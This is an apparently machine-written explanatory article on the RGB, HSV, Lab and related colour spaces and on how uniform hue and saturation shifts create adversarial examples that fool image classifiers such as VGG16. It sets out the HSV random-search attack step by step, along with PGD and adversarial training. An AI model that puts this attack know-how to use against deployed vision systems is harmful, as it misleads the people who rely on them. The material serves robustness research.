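# Colour spaces (RGB, HSV, Lab) and colour-based adversarial examples

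## Digital images, classifiers and adversarial examples

A colour-based adversarial example is a picture whose colours someone has altered so that an image-recognition program mislabels it, although a person can still tell what it shows. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) gave an early demonstration using small photographs of animals and vehicles. Hosseini and Poovendran moved every colour in a photograph the same distance round the colour wheel and made all the colours more or less vivid by the same amount. A green frog might turn purple, but its outline did not change and a person would still call it a frog. VGG16, a neural network for recognising images, labelled 93.6% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. They then tried up to 1,000 colour shifts on each photograph, stopping at the first one that caused an error, and the network's accuracy fell to 5.7%.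 A single random shift was enough for more than 14% of the photographs.

Better networks have long since replaced VGG16, which dates from 2014, but newer models can still be sensitive to colour. *ColorBench* (2025), a test for newer models that take both images and text as input, includes recoloured images on which most of the models changed their answers and others on which most did not.

### Pixels and class scores

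A digital image is a grid of pixels, each of which holds three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit encoding, these are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers often divide by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1.

The photographs in the opening case come from CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets used for most experiments in this field. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture is only 32 pixels wide and 32 high, which makes 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers. The file lists all the red values first, then all the green, then all the blue.

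A classifier is a function from an image's pixel values to a label. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the steps in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The network passes the pixel values through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function, and it ends with one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. If the logits for frog, cat and ship are 2, 1 and 0.1, softmax turns them into about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the label is "frog". To change the label, an attacker only needs to make one other logit larger than the frog's.

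Carlini and Wagner add that they do not convert images into HSV or similar colour spaces, because the networks act on the raw pixel values. VGG16 also received red, green and blue values when Hosseini and Poovendran attacked it, although they used HSV to choose the change.

The other dataset is the subset of ImageNet that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues prepared for a yearly competition and described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers withheld the test labels, so outside researchers usually work with the validation images. The classes include 120 dog breeds, so an ImageNet classifier may confuse two kinds of terrier, while a CIFAR-10 error involves classes as different as frogs and ships. Coat colour may help identify a dog's breed, whereas colour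 does not help identify a truck.

Both datasets are close to solved for unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the best undefended models reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

### The smallest change that alters the label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it while a person would still give it the original label. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Most work since then has posed the attack as a minimisation problem:

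minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, δ lists the amount to add to each value, F gives the classifier's label, and ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. The altered values must also stay within the valid range. Szegedy and colleagues solved a version of this problem for AlexNet, a well-known network at the time, and made it label various photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps.

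The formula uses a small ‖δ‖ as a proxy for a change that a person would not notice, so the way we measure the size of δ matters a great deal. Carlini and Wagner list three widely used measures. L0 counts the pixels that have changed. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

An image of two pixels, both red and the left one brighter, is enough to show how L2 and L∞ behave:

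| Image | Left pixel (R, G, B) | Right pixel (R, G, B) | L∞ of the change | L2 of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 50, 50 | 150, 50, 50 | – | – |
| Faint noise | 208, 42, 58 | 142, 58, 42 | 8 | 19.6 |
| Red turned to green | 50, 200, 50 | 50, 150, 50 | 150 | 255 |

The noise changes each of the six numbers by 8, and few people would notice it. The recolouring changes the left pixel by (−150, +150, 0) and the right pixel by (−100, +100, 0), which makes it more than ten times as large as the noise by either norm. Yet the left pixel is still the brighter of the two and the border between them has not moved, so a picture of a car recoloured this way would still show a car, but a green one.

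The gap in L2 grows in a full picture, because L2 adds up over pixels and L∞ does not. Bunzel's comparison of defended CIFAR-10 models uses two standard limits, an L∞ of 8/255 and an L2 of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing a CIFAR-10 picture filled with the left pixel's red to the matching green gives an L∞ of 150/255, nearly 19 times the limit, and an L2 of about 26.6, about 53 times the limit.

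The rationale for the small limits is that an 8-bit image discards any difference finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not respond to differences of that order, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They also explained that networks respond anyway because many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n. With 3,072 inputs, an ε of 0.03 and an average weight size of 0.05, the score rises by about 4.6, far more than the gap of 1 between frog and cat in the example above.

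However, the norms can overstate or understate how different two images look to a person. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation produces a large norm although a person hardly notices it, while deleting a few edges can alter what a person sees but produces only a small norm. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes more generally that closeness in these norms may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

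A uniform colour change, like the slight rotation, can alter pixel values a lot without being obvious. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) contrasts additive attacks, which may add a different amount to each pixel, with functional attacks, which apply one function to every pixel. Pixels that matched before a functional attack still match afterwards, which helps preserve the boundaries and shading people use to recognise things. An additive attack has to stay small, because separate changes of 150 to each pixel would hide the picture in noise, but a functional attack can change the values much more before anyone notices.

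### How attackers search, and how adversarial training responds

The standard way to find δ uses the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low score, and its gradient tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick, takes many smaller ones:

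xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

In this formula y is the correct label, α is the step size, and Π moves any value beyond the limit back to it. In one setting, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 under a limit of 8, so without Π a pixel value could have changed by as much as 14.

PGD needs white-box access, which means the attacker knows the network's design and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) explain in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that some black-box attackers can send images to the model and use its outputs, while others cannot. The search for the shifts that fooled VGG16 used random trials and needed only the label the network returned each time, so black-box access would have been enough.

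A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, as with the ostriches. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label and is easier.

An adversarial example transfers when it is made for one model and another model also misclassifies it. Transfer lets an attacker target the second model without access to it. Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer on handwritten digits with six small models. Depending on the pair, the second model misclassified between 2% and 87% of the examples made for the first.

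The main defence against these attacks is adversarial training, in which the model learns to classify adversarial examples correctly by training on new ones generated as it learns. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change δ, within a permitted set S, that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the network's weights to make that worst loss small. On CIFAR-10, with S allowing each value to move by up to 8 out of 255, their trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. Its accuracy was 64.2% on adversarial images transferred from a separately trained copy. A network of the same design with ordinary training classified 95.2% of clean images correctly. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has since reached 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under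 a stronger battery of attacks at the same limit. However, adversarial training gives grounds for confidence only about changes inside S, and the red-to-green change in the table lies far outside it.

Papers report an attack's success rate, the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. This rate depends on which images are counted. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) counts only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, because otherwise an attacker could leave a misclassified image unchanged and claim a success. By this measure, VGG16's fall in accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7% is a success rate of about 94%, assuming that the images it misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified.

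### Attacks without a pixel limit

Norm-bounded perturbations are changes to an image that stay under a fixed limit in pixel values. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed dropping this limit. In its contest, an attacker could submit any image that unmistakably showed a bird or a bicycle, and won if the model confidently classified it as the other. Because there was no original image to take the correct label from, the organisers required a panel of human judges to agree on the label unanimously.

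Later usage is narrower. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) uses the term for large, visible modifications of an image that do not disturb how a person normally sees it. Fazlija and colleagues also require that the result not strike people as modified, and they turn this into a formal test with human raters. An unrestricted adversarial example in this sense may change pixel values by any amount but is meant to look unmodified. The colour-shifted photographs of the opening case clearly meet the first condition, but a purple frog may not meet the second, since a viewer can recognise the animal at once and still suspect tampering.

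Without the pixel limit, attackers need another way to restrict the change, and colour spaces can help. A colour space is a coordinate system that gives each colour a set of numbers, usually three, such as the red, green and blue values of a pixel. Attackers use colour spaces for two purposes.

One use of a colour space in an adversarial attack is to define which changes the attack may make. Hosseini and Poovendran used HSV, whose coordinates are hue, saturation and value. They allowed one shift in hue and one in saturation for the whole picture and kept value fixed, so their attack searched over two numbers, whereas an ordinary attack on the same picture searches over 3,072.

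The other use of a colour space is to measure how visible a change is. The attacker may still alter pixels individually, but replaces the plain L2 norm with a distance that better matches what people see. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) describes a simple way to do this within an existing attack, by putting a conversion from another colour space in front of the classifier and weighting the L2 norm in that space.

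Laidlaw and Feizi's attack maps each of an image's colours to a new one through a single smooth function, and limits how far any colour may move along each axis of the chosen colour space. They ran it in RGB, where the distance between colours corresponds only weakly to perceived difference, and in CIELUV, which was designed to match perception more closely. In their published comparison, the RGB version had bright green blotches and the CIELUV version looked more realistic.

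## How RGB, HSV and Lab describe the same colour

RGB, HSV and Lab can each describe any colour in an ordinary digital image, and fixed formulas convert one into another. The spaces differ in which colours share a coordinate and which colours lie close together. An attacker who holds one coordinate fixed, or stays within a set distance of the original colour, can therefore make different changes in each space. This section illustrates the formulas with a single burnt orange pixel, RGB (200, 80, 40).

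### sRGB and its gamma curve

A pixel's three numbers specify a colour only if a standard fixes which red, green and blue they refer to and how much light each number stands for. For most images that standard is sRGB, which Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft proposed in *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet* (Stokes, Anderson and colleagues, 1996). W3C's *CSS Color Module Level 4*, a draft standard for colour on web pages, requires browsers to treat any image without a colour profile as sRGB. CIFAR-10 stores pixel values with no profile, so sRGB is the natural assumption there too.

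The stored numbers are not proportional to light. A value of 128 is about half of 255, but a screen showing it gives off only about 22% as much light. If c is a stored value divided by 255, the amount of light is:

linear = c / 12.92, if c is at most 0.04045

linear = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, otherwise

The reverse step, from light back to a stored value, is:

c = 12.92 × linear, if linear is at most 0.0031308

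c = 1.055 × linear^(1/2.4) − 0.055, otherwise

This is the gamma curve, named after the exponent. Overall, it is close to a plain power of 2.2, the average Hewlett-Packard measured on computer monitors of many brands. The curve also suits the eye, which notices much smaller differences in light between dark shades than between pale ones. Stokes and colleagues point out that an 8-bit file without the curve would store a middle grey as 46. Only 46 steps would be left for everything darker, and viewers would see bands where the shading should be smooth. With the curve, the grey halfway up Lab's lightness scale has the value 119.

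The curve turns the orange pixel's values of (200, 80, 40) into linear amounts of 0.578, 0.080 and 0.021. The stored red value is 2.5 times the green value, but the pixel's linear amount of red light is about seven times its amount of green.

### Hue, saturation and value

HSV rearranges the stored numbers without decoding them. Let M be the largest of R, G and B, let m be the smallest, and let C = M − m. Then:

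V = M

S = C / M (or 0 for black)

Hue is an angle on a colour wheel with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. The formula depends on which channel is largest:

| Largest channel | Hue |
|---|---|
| Red | 60° × (G − B) / C, plus 360° if the result is negative |
| Green | 60° × ((B − R) / C + 2) |
| Blue | 60° × ((R − G) / C + 4) |

For the orange, M is 200, m is 40 and C is 160. Value is 200/255 = 0.784, saturation is 160/200 = 0.8, and hue is 60° × 40/160 = 15°.

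To go back, set C = V × S, m = V − C and X = C × (1 − |(H/60° mod 2) − 1|). The hue determines where C and X go, and the last step adds m to all three channels:

| Hue | Red, green, blue before adding m |
|---|---|
| 0° to 60° | C, X, 0 |
| 60° to 120° | X, C, 0 |
| 120° to 180° | 0, C, X |
| 180° to 240° | 0, X, C |
| 240° to 300° | X, 0, C |
| 300° to 360° | C, 0, X |

Suppose an attacker rotates the orange's hue by 180°, to 195°. On the 0 to 255 scale, C is still 160, m is still 40, and X is 160 × (1 − 0.25) = 120. The fourth row gives (0, 120, 160), and adding 40 to each channel gives RGB (40, 160, 200), a medium blue. A half-turn can also be computed by subtracting each of the original channels from M + m. Here M + m is 240, and subtracting 200, 80 and 40 from it gives the same blue.

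HSV is convenient for attackers because any hue, combined with any saturation and value between 0 and 1, gives a valid RGB colour. Rotating the hue therefore never produces a colour that the file cannot store.

### From light to Lab

Lab starts from the light itself. The first step converts linear RGB into XYZ, a system that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) published in 1931 from experiments in which people matched colours. For sRGB the conversion is:

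X = 0.4124 R + 0.3576 G + 0.1805 B

Y = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

Z = 0.0193 R + 0.1192 G + 0.9505 B

Y is luminance, the amount of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity. At full strength, green contributes almost ten times as much luminance as blue, but V in HSV treats all three channels alike.

The second step, which the CIE added in 1976, compresses XYZ in a way that resembles the eye's own response:

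L = 116 f(Y/Yₙ) − 16

a = 500 (f(X/Xₙ) − f(Y/Yₙ))

b = 200 (f(Y/Yₙ) − f(Z/Zₙ))

The function f(t) is the cube root of t when t exceeds (6/29)³, or about 0.0089. Below that, it is the linear function t / (3 × (6/29)²) + 4/29. L runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Positive a means reddish and negative a means greenish, while positive b means yellowish and negative b means bluish. Both a and b are 0 for a neutral grey.

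Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ are the coordinates of white. The values in this section use D65, the daylight white of sRGB, whose coordinates are 0.9505, 1 and 1.0890. W3C uses D50, a slightly yellower white common in printing. Pure blue has a lightness of 32.3 with D65 and 29.6 with D50, so two papers can correctly report slightly different Lab values for the same pixel.

For the orange, XYZ is (0.271, 0.182, 0.041). The three values of f are 0.658, 0.566 and 0.335, and Lab is (49.7, 45.8, 46.3).

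*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* describes the step from RGB to XYZ as a matrix multiplication, but leaves out the gamma decoding needed first to make the RGB values linear. Without decoding, the orange would get a lightness of 69.6, which is 20 units too high. The colour differences in the paper that can be reproduced match those computed from decoded values, so the step seems to be missing only from the description.

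The way back runs the same steps in reverse. Compute f for Y as (L + 16)/116, add a/500 to get f for X, subtract b/200 to get f for Z, invert f, and multiply by the white. Then:

R = 3.2406 X − 1.5372 Y − 0.4986 Z

G = −0.9689 X + 1.8758 Y + 0.0415 Z

B = 0.0557 X − 0.2040 Y + 1.0570 Z

The gamma curve then turns these linear amounts into stored values. Because of the minus signs, a Lab colour can require a negative amount of red, green or blue light.

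Lab also has a polar form, LCh, which replaces a and b with a distance and an angle. The distance, √(a² + b²), is called chroma and measures how far a colour is from grey. The angle is the Lab hue. The orange has a chroma of 65. Its Lab hue is 45° and its HSV hue is 15°, because Lab and HSV space colours differently around the hue circle.

### CIELUV and the luma-chroma spaces

The CIE adopted a second space, CIELUV, in the same year as Lab. It has the same L but different colour axes:

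u = 13 L (u′ − u′ₙ), where u′ = 4X / (X + 15Y + 3Z)

v = 13 L (v′ − v′ₙ), where v′ = 9Y / (X + 15Y + 3Z)

White has u′ₙ = 0.1978 and v′ₙ = 0.4683. According to *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, CIELUV and Lab predict perceived differences about equally well, so it probably matters little that Laidlaw and Feizi chose CIELUV while other attackers chose Lab.

The luma-chroma spaces come from television and are much cheaper to compute. They work on stored values, with no decoding, and separate a rough measure of lightness, called luma, from two colour signals:

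Y′ = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Pb = 0.564 (B − Y′)

Pr = 0.713 (R − Y′)

This is YPbPr, and YCbCr is its digital version. The form used in JPEG files adds 128 to the two colour signals so that all three signals fit between 0 and 255. High-definition television uses different weights. Because every step is a weighted sum, the conversion has a constant gradient and an exact inverse, which makes these spaces convenient to use in an attack. Luma only approximates lightness, and the approximation is worst for vivid colours.

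### Value is not lightness

The table shows the orange and its rotated counterpart in each of these spaces, along with pure yellow and pure blue, whose HSV hues are also exactly 180° apart.

| | Orange | Orange, hue + 180° | Pure yellow | Pure blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 200, 80, 40 | 40, 160, 200 | 255, 255, 0 | 0, 0, 255 |
| HSV | 15°, 0.80, 0.784 | 195°, 0.80, 0.784 | 60°, 1, 1 | 240°, 1, 1 |
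| Linear RGB | 0.578, 0.080, 0.021 | 0.021, 0.352, 0.578 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| XYZ | 0.271, 0.182, 0.041 | 0.239, 0.298, 0.591 | 0.770, 0.928, 0.139 | 0.181, 0.072, 0.951 |
| Lab | 49.7, 45.8, 46.3 | 61.4, −18.4, −29.6 | 97.1, −21.6, 94.5 | 32.3, 79.2, −107.9 |
| CIELUV | 49.7, 96.5, 36.2 | 61.4, −40.3, −43.7 | 97.1, 7.7, 106.8 | 32.3, −9.4, −130.3 |
| YCbCr | 111, 88, 191 | 129, 168, 65 | 226, 1, 149 | 29, 255, 107 |

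The rotation leaves the orange's value at 0.784 but raises its lightness from 49.7 to 61.4. The resulting blue has 64% more luminance than the orange, mostly because its green channel, which contributes most to luminance, has doubled. In the extreme case of pure yellow and pure blue, both colours have the highest possible value, but yellow has nearly 13 times the luminance of blue and is almost as light as white. Some image editors use HSL, a relative of HSV whose third coordinate is called lightness. The name is misleading because, as W3C notes, yellow and blue both have an HSL lightness of 50%.

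Keeping V fixed therefore does not keep lightness fixed, so a hue shift also changes the pattern of light and dark in a picture. In the two-pixel image from the previous section, the red pixels (200, 50, 50) and (150, 50, 50) have lightnesses of 45.4 and 36.0. Shifting their hue to green raises these to 71.0 and 54.8 and widens the gap from 9.4 to 16.2, although each pixel's V stays the same.

A hue shift can reverse the lightness contrast in a picture. If a yellow ball lies on a blue cloth, the ball is 65 units lighter than the cloth, and after a half-turn of hue it is 65 units darker. The V channel is 1 everywhere both before and after the shift, so the ball is invisible in it. Hosseini and Poovendran fixed V to keep shapes recognisable, and outlines usually survive, but black-and-white copies of the original and shifted pictures can look quite different. A classifier that errs on the shifted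 picture may therefore be reacting to the new shading as well as the new hue.

### Distance as a measure of difference

Perceptual uniformity means that equal distances in a colour space look like equal differences in colour. The CIE intended Lab to have this property, at least approximately, so that the straight-line distance between two colours could serve as their colour difference:

ΔE = √((ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)²)

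RGB distance is a worse measure of how different colours look. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* illustrates this with three crosses on a pure blue background, all equally far from it in RGB. Each cross changes one channel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Change from RGB (0, 0, 255) | RGB distance | ΔE |
|---|---|---|
| 51 more red | 51 | 3.0 |
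| 51 more green | 51 | 17.2 |
| 51 less blue | 51 | 22.0 |

The three changes are equally large in RGB under both L2 and L∞, but in Lab the second is more than five times as large as the first. (The paper reports 76.94 for its third cross, but the formulas give about 22 for the loss of blue.) An attacker with a fixed limit on RGB distance may use it up on changes that are easy to see, while one who measures in Lab can make larger changes where they are less visible.

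RGB distance differs from perceived colour difference mostly because it treats the three channels alike. Along the greys, where the channels change together, the gamma curve keeps equal RGB steps fairly even in lightness. Going from grey 20 to grey 40 raises L by 9.8, and going from 200 to 220 raises it by 7.2, although the second step adds about ten times as much light.

Recolouring is still a large change in Lab distance. Turning the orange's hue halfway round the colour wheel gives a ΔE of 100, and turning the red pixel (200, 50, 50) green gives 129, while faint noise of 8 steps per channel gives about 6. A limit on Lab distance therefore suits an attacker who wants the change to go unseen, but it rules out most of the changes a hue shift can make.

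### Where Lab's uniformity fails

Lab is only approximately uniform, and it is least uniform among the blues. According to W3C (2022), colours that share a Lab hue between 270° and 330° do not look the same hue, so a vivid blue turns visibly purple as its chroma falls. In its example, an equal mixture of blue and white in LCh keeps the Lab hue of 301° but looks "quite purple". With D65 white, the mixture is about RGB (179, 139, 255), which has clearly more red than green. An attacker who fades a blue sky in Lab without changing its Lab hue may therefore turn it violet.

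Lab also exaggerates differences between vivid colours. A change in chroma is less noticeable in a vivid colour than in one close to grey, but plain ΔE counts the two equally. A limit of 5 units, for example, is therefore stricter than necessary for a bright red flower but allows more noticeable changes to a grey pavement. CIEDE2000, a more complicated formula, corrects much of this but does not stop blues from shifting towards purple.

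HSV is not designed to be perceptually uniform, and its hues are spaced much less evenly than Lab's. W3C compares two pairs of vivid colours whose hues are 30° apart in HSL, which has the same hue as HSV. The blues at 220° and 250° look fairly similar, while the golden yellow at 50° and the yellow-green at 80° look very different. In Oklab, a 2020 successor to Lab that Björn Ottosson fitted to data on similar-looking colours, the two gaps are 6° and 36°. Shifting every HSV hue in a picture by the same angle therefore changes some objects far more noticeably than others.

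### Greys, dark pixels and gradients

Hue is circular, so ordinary arithmetic on it can give wrong results. Hues of 359° and 1° are both red and only 2° apart, but subtracting them gives 358° and averaging them gives 180°, which is cyan. Limiting or averaging hue changes therefore requires measuring around the circle.

Greys have no defined hue, because the hue formula divides by C, which is 0 for them. Near grey, hue is defined but very unstable. RGB (129, 128, 128) has a hue of 0°, (128, 129, 128) has 120° and (128, 128, 129) has 240°, so a change too small to see can shift the hue by 120°. Lab's hue angle has the same problem, but a and b do not, because they approach 0 as a colour approaches grey.

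An HSV attack that rotates hue cannot change a pure grey, which has no hue, so it barely alters a photograph of a white cat on snow. Raising saturation does change a grey, but the resulting hue is arbitrary because software usually stores a hue of 0° where none exists. Adding 0.3 to the saturation of (128, 128, 128), for example, gives about (128, 90, 90), a dull pink.

Saturation is just as unreliable for dark pixels. RGB (2, 1, 0) looks black, but its saturation is 1, the same as for pure yellow, because S is calculated by dividing by the largest channel. These errors are hard to see because V is tiny.

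The gradients of hue and V also cause problems for gradient-based attacks. In the orange pixel, raising green by one step moves the hue by 60/160, or about 0.4°. In a near-grey pixel with C equal to 2, the same step moves it by 30°, and at grey the hue gradient does not exist. The gradient of V is 1 for the largest channel and 0 for the other two, so it jumps when a different channel becomes the largest.

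Converting HSV back to RGB is much easier, because the formulas are smooth within each 60° hue sector and have kinks only at the boundaries. An attacker who shifts the colours of a whole picture can convert it to HSV once and then needs gradients only for the conversion back to RGB.

Converting to and from Lab is less troublesome. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* notes that the conversions are continuous and piecewise differentiable, which is enough to place one in front of a classifier and compute gradients through both. The function f is linear near 0, which helps because a cube root alone would have an infinite slope at black.

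### When a Lab edit leaves the gamut

A gamut is the set of colours that a given RGB encoding can represent. By W3C's figures, the sRGB gamut has a volume of 0.82 million cubic units in Lab space. A box with L from 0 to 100 and with a and b from −125 to 125 has a volume of 6.25 million, so only about 13% of the Lab triples in it correspond to a colour that an sRGB file can store. An attacker who edits an image in Lab can therefore easily produce colours outside the sRGB gamut.

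Reversing the signs of a and b in Lab while keeping L the same gives the orange its opposite hue without the rise in lightness that HSV caused. The result is (49.7, −45.8, −46.3). Converting it back to RGB gives linear amounts of −0.225 for red, 0.265 for green and 0.553 for blue, but no screen can emit a negative amount of red light.

The usual remedy is clipping, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Here it produces RGB (0, 141, 196), which is (55.1, −11.7, −37.3) in Lab. L has still risen by 5.4, nearly half of the 11.7 that the HSV rotation added, because the negative red value had been reducing luminance and clipping raised it to 0. The Lab hue is now 253° instead of the intended 225°, and chroma has dropped from 65 to 39.

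Clipping shifts the hue because it changes the proportions of the three channels. W3C gives an example at the upper end of the range, with linear red, green and blue values of 0.5, 1 and 3. Clipping cuts the blue from 3 to 1 and leaves red and green unchanged, which shifts the hue by 69° in the polar form of Oklab.

The same problem occurs in web colour design. In a discussion of W3C's drafts, Menke (2025) attributes inconsistent lightness between shades of a colour partly to naive clipping, and expects proper gamut mapping to remove the shift. Gamut mapping replaces a colour outside the gamut with one inside it that looks as similar as possible. One common method keeps lightness and hue fixed and lowers chroma until the colour fits. For the reversed orange, this gives about RGB (0, 130, 153), with a lightness of 49.8. Chroma falls from 65 to about 30, and an attacker may find the duller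 blue less effective.

Pale colours leave the least room for adding tint at constant lightness. At a lightness of 100 the gamut contains only white, so any tint added to a white pixel without changing L falls outside it. A contributor to *Evaluate static gamut mapping algorithms for oklab/oklch spaces*, another discussion among the drafters, observed that clipping spoils very light colours most, even those only slightly outside the gamut, and is much more acceptable for medium and dark ones. In a photograph, the areas most at risk from clipping are therefore skies, snow and white fur. Researchers who claim that an attack holds lightness fixed should measure L again on the final 8-bit image, after clipping and rounding.

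## Shifting the hue and saturation of a whole image

### The forerunner: photographic negatives

The HSV shift attack grew out of experiments with photographic negatives. A negative replaces each channel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − x, so white turns black and red turns cyan. In *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits. It correctly labelled 99.2% of ordinary test images but only 6.7% of the negatives of its own training images, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing. They suggested that such networks might only be memorising their inputs.

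Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) softened this conclusion in a longer version of the work, *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*. They used negatives of test images, added the CIFAR-10 dataset, and asked ten people to sort traffic signs by matching them to a chart of the possible classes.

| Images | Who classified them | Correct on ordinary images | Correct on negatives |
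|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small network | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-style network | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| Traffic signs, colour | VGG-style network | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| Traffic signs, grey | VGG-style network | 98.1% | 12.3% |
| Traffic signs, colour | People | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| Traffic signs, grey | People | 98.0% | 96.4% |

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the smaller drop on CIFAR-10 to its varied training images. Birds come in many colours, so a network trained on them has to learn to tolerate some variation in colour, whereas traffic signs of one class all look alike. The grey signs have no hue to change, yet the network did as badly on their negatives as on those of the coloured signs, so reversing light and dark is enough to cause the failure.

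The paper called these images semantic adversarial examples, meaning altered inputs that a person still recognises as the same object but the model misclassifies. Negatives are a crude attack, though, because each picture has only one, so the attacker has nothing else to try if the classifier labels it correctly. People also find negatives harder to recognise than recoloured pictures, as Hosseini and Poovendran noted when they moved on to HSV.

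In HSV terms, a negative turns the hue by 180° and swaps light and dark. The burnt orange (200, 80, 40) becomes the blue (55, 175, 215), which is close to the blue produced by turning the hue alone. But a very dark orange, (40, 16, 8), becomes (215, 239, 247), which is almost white. Turning its hue by 180° with value held fixed gives (8, 32, 40), which is still dark. The 2018 attack changes the hue without swapping light and dark.

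### The constrained problem

Hosseini and Poovendran began with a very general problem:

find x\* subject to Ω(x\*) = Ω(x) and F(x\*) ≠ F(x)

F is the classifier, as before, and Ω stands for human vision, so the first condition requires a person to see the same object in both pictures. The size of the change no longer matters. No program can evaluate Ω, so the first condition needs a substitute that a computer can check.

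They found one in shape bias, the tendency of people to name objects by their shape rather than their colour. If value carries the shape while hue and saturation carry only colour, then keeping value fixed should keep the object recognisable:

find x\* subject to V\* = V and F(x\*) ≠ F(x)

This condition still lets every pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture take its own hue and saturation, which gives the attacker 2,048 numbers to choose. Neighbouring pixels on a frog's back could turn red, blue and yellow at random, making it look speckled. Hosseini and Poovendran therefore shift all pixels by the same two amounts, δH for hue and δS for saturation, so a smooth green back can turn purple and stay smooth.

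They also wanted the change in saturation to be small, because a large decrease turns a picture grey and a large increase makes it garish. The full problem is:

minimise |δS| subject to

H\* = (H + δH) mod 1

S\* = clip(S + δS, 0, 1)

V\* = V

F(x\*) ≠ F(x)

Hue runs from 0 to 1 here, so a δH of 0.5 is a half-turn around the colour wheel. The "mod 1" wraps any hue that passes 1 back around from 0. Saturation isn't circular, so clipping keeps it between 0 and 1.

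Keeping the saturation shift small has another benefit, because hue is unstable near grey. Adding 0.3 to the saturation of the near-identical greys (129, 128, 128) and (128, 129, 128) turns the first into a dull pink, (129, 89, 89), and the second into a dull green, (89, 129, 89). On a grey road or a white wall, applying the same shift to every pixel can therefore bring back the speckle it was meant to avoid.

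### The algorithm, line by line

The search uses nothing more than random numbers:

1. Convert the picture to HSV, and set the maximum number of trials, N, to 1,000.
2. For each trial i, counting from 0 to N − 1, draw δH at random from the whole range 0 to 1.
3. Draw δS at random from the range −i/N to i/N.
4. Add δH to every pixel's hue and δS to every pixel's saturation, with the wrapping and clipping above, and leave value alone.
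5. Give the new picture to the classifier. If the label differs from the one it gave the original, return the picture and stop.
6. If all N trials fail, return nothing.

On the first trial i is 0, so only the hue changes. The range for saturation then widens steadily, to ±0.1 at i = 100 and ±0.5 at i = 500. Suppose the search draws a δH of 0.5 and a δS of −0.2 at i = 250. The burnt orange, with a hue of 15° and a saturation of 0.8, moves to 195° and 0.6. Its value stays at 200 on the 0 to 255 scale, and converting back gives RGB (80, 170, 200), a paler blue than the hue shift alone would produce.

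The algorithm returns the first shift that works, even though one with a smaller |δS| may exist, so it does not strictly solve the minimisation problem. The widening range only makes small shifts more likely, because the search tries them first.

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can choose the two shifts by gradient descent instead of drawing them at random, as in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023).

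### Results on an undefended network

The full search cut VGG16's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first trial, which changes only the hue, fooled the network on more than 14% of the pictures. Adversarial training against small pixel changes barely helped, while training on colour-shifted pictures helped a good deal.

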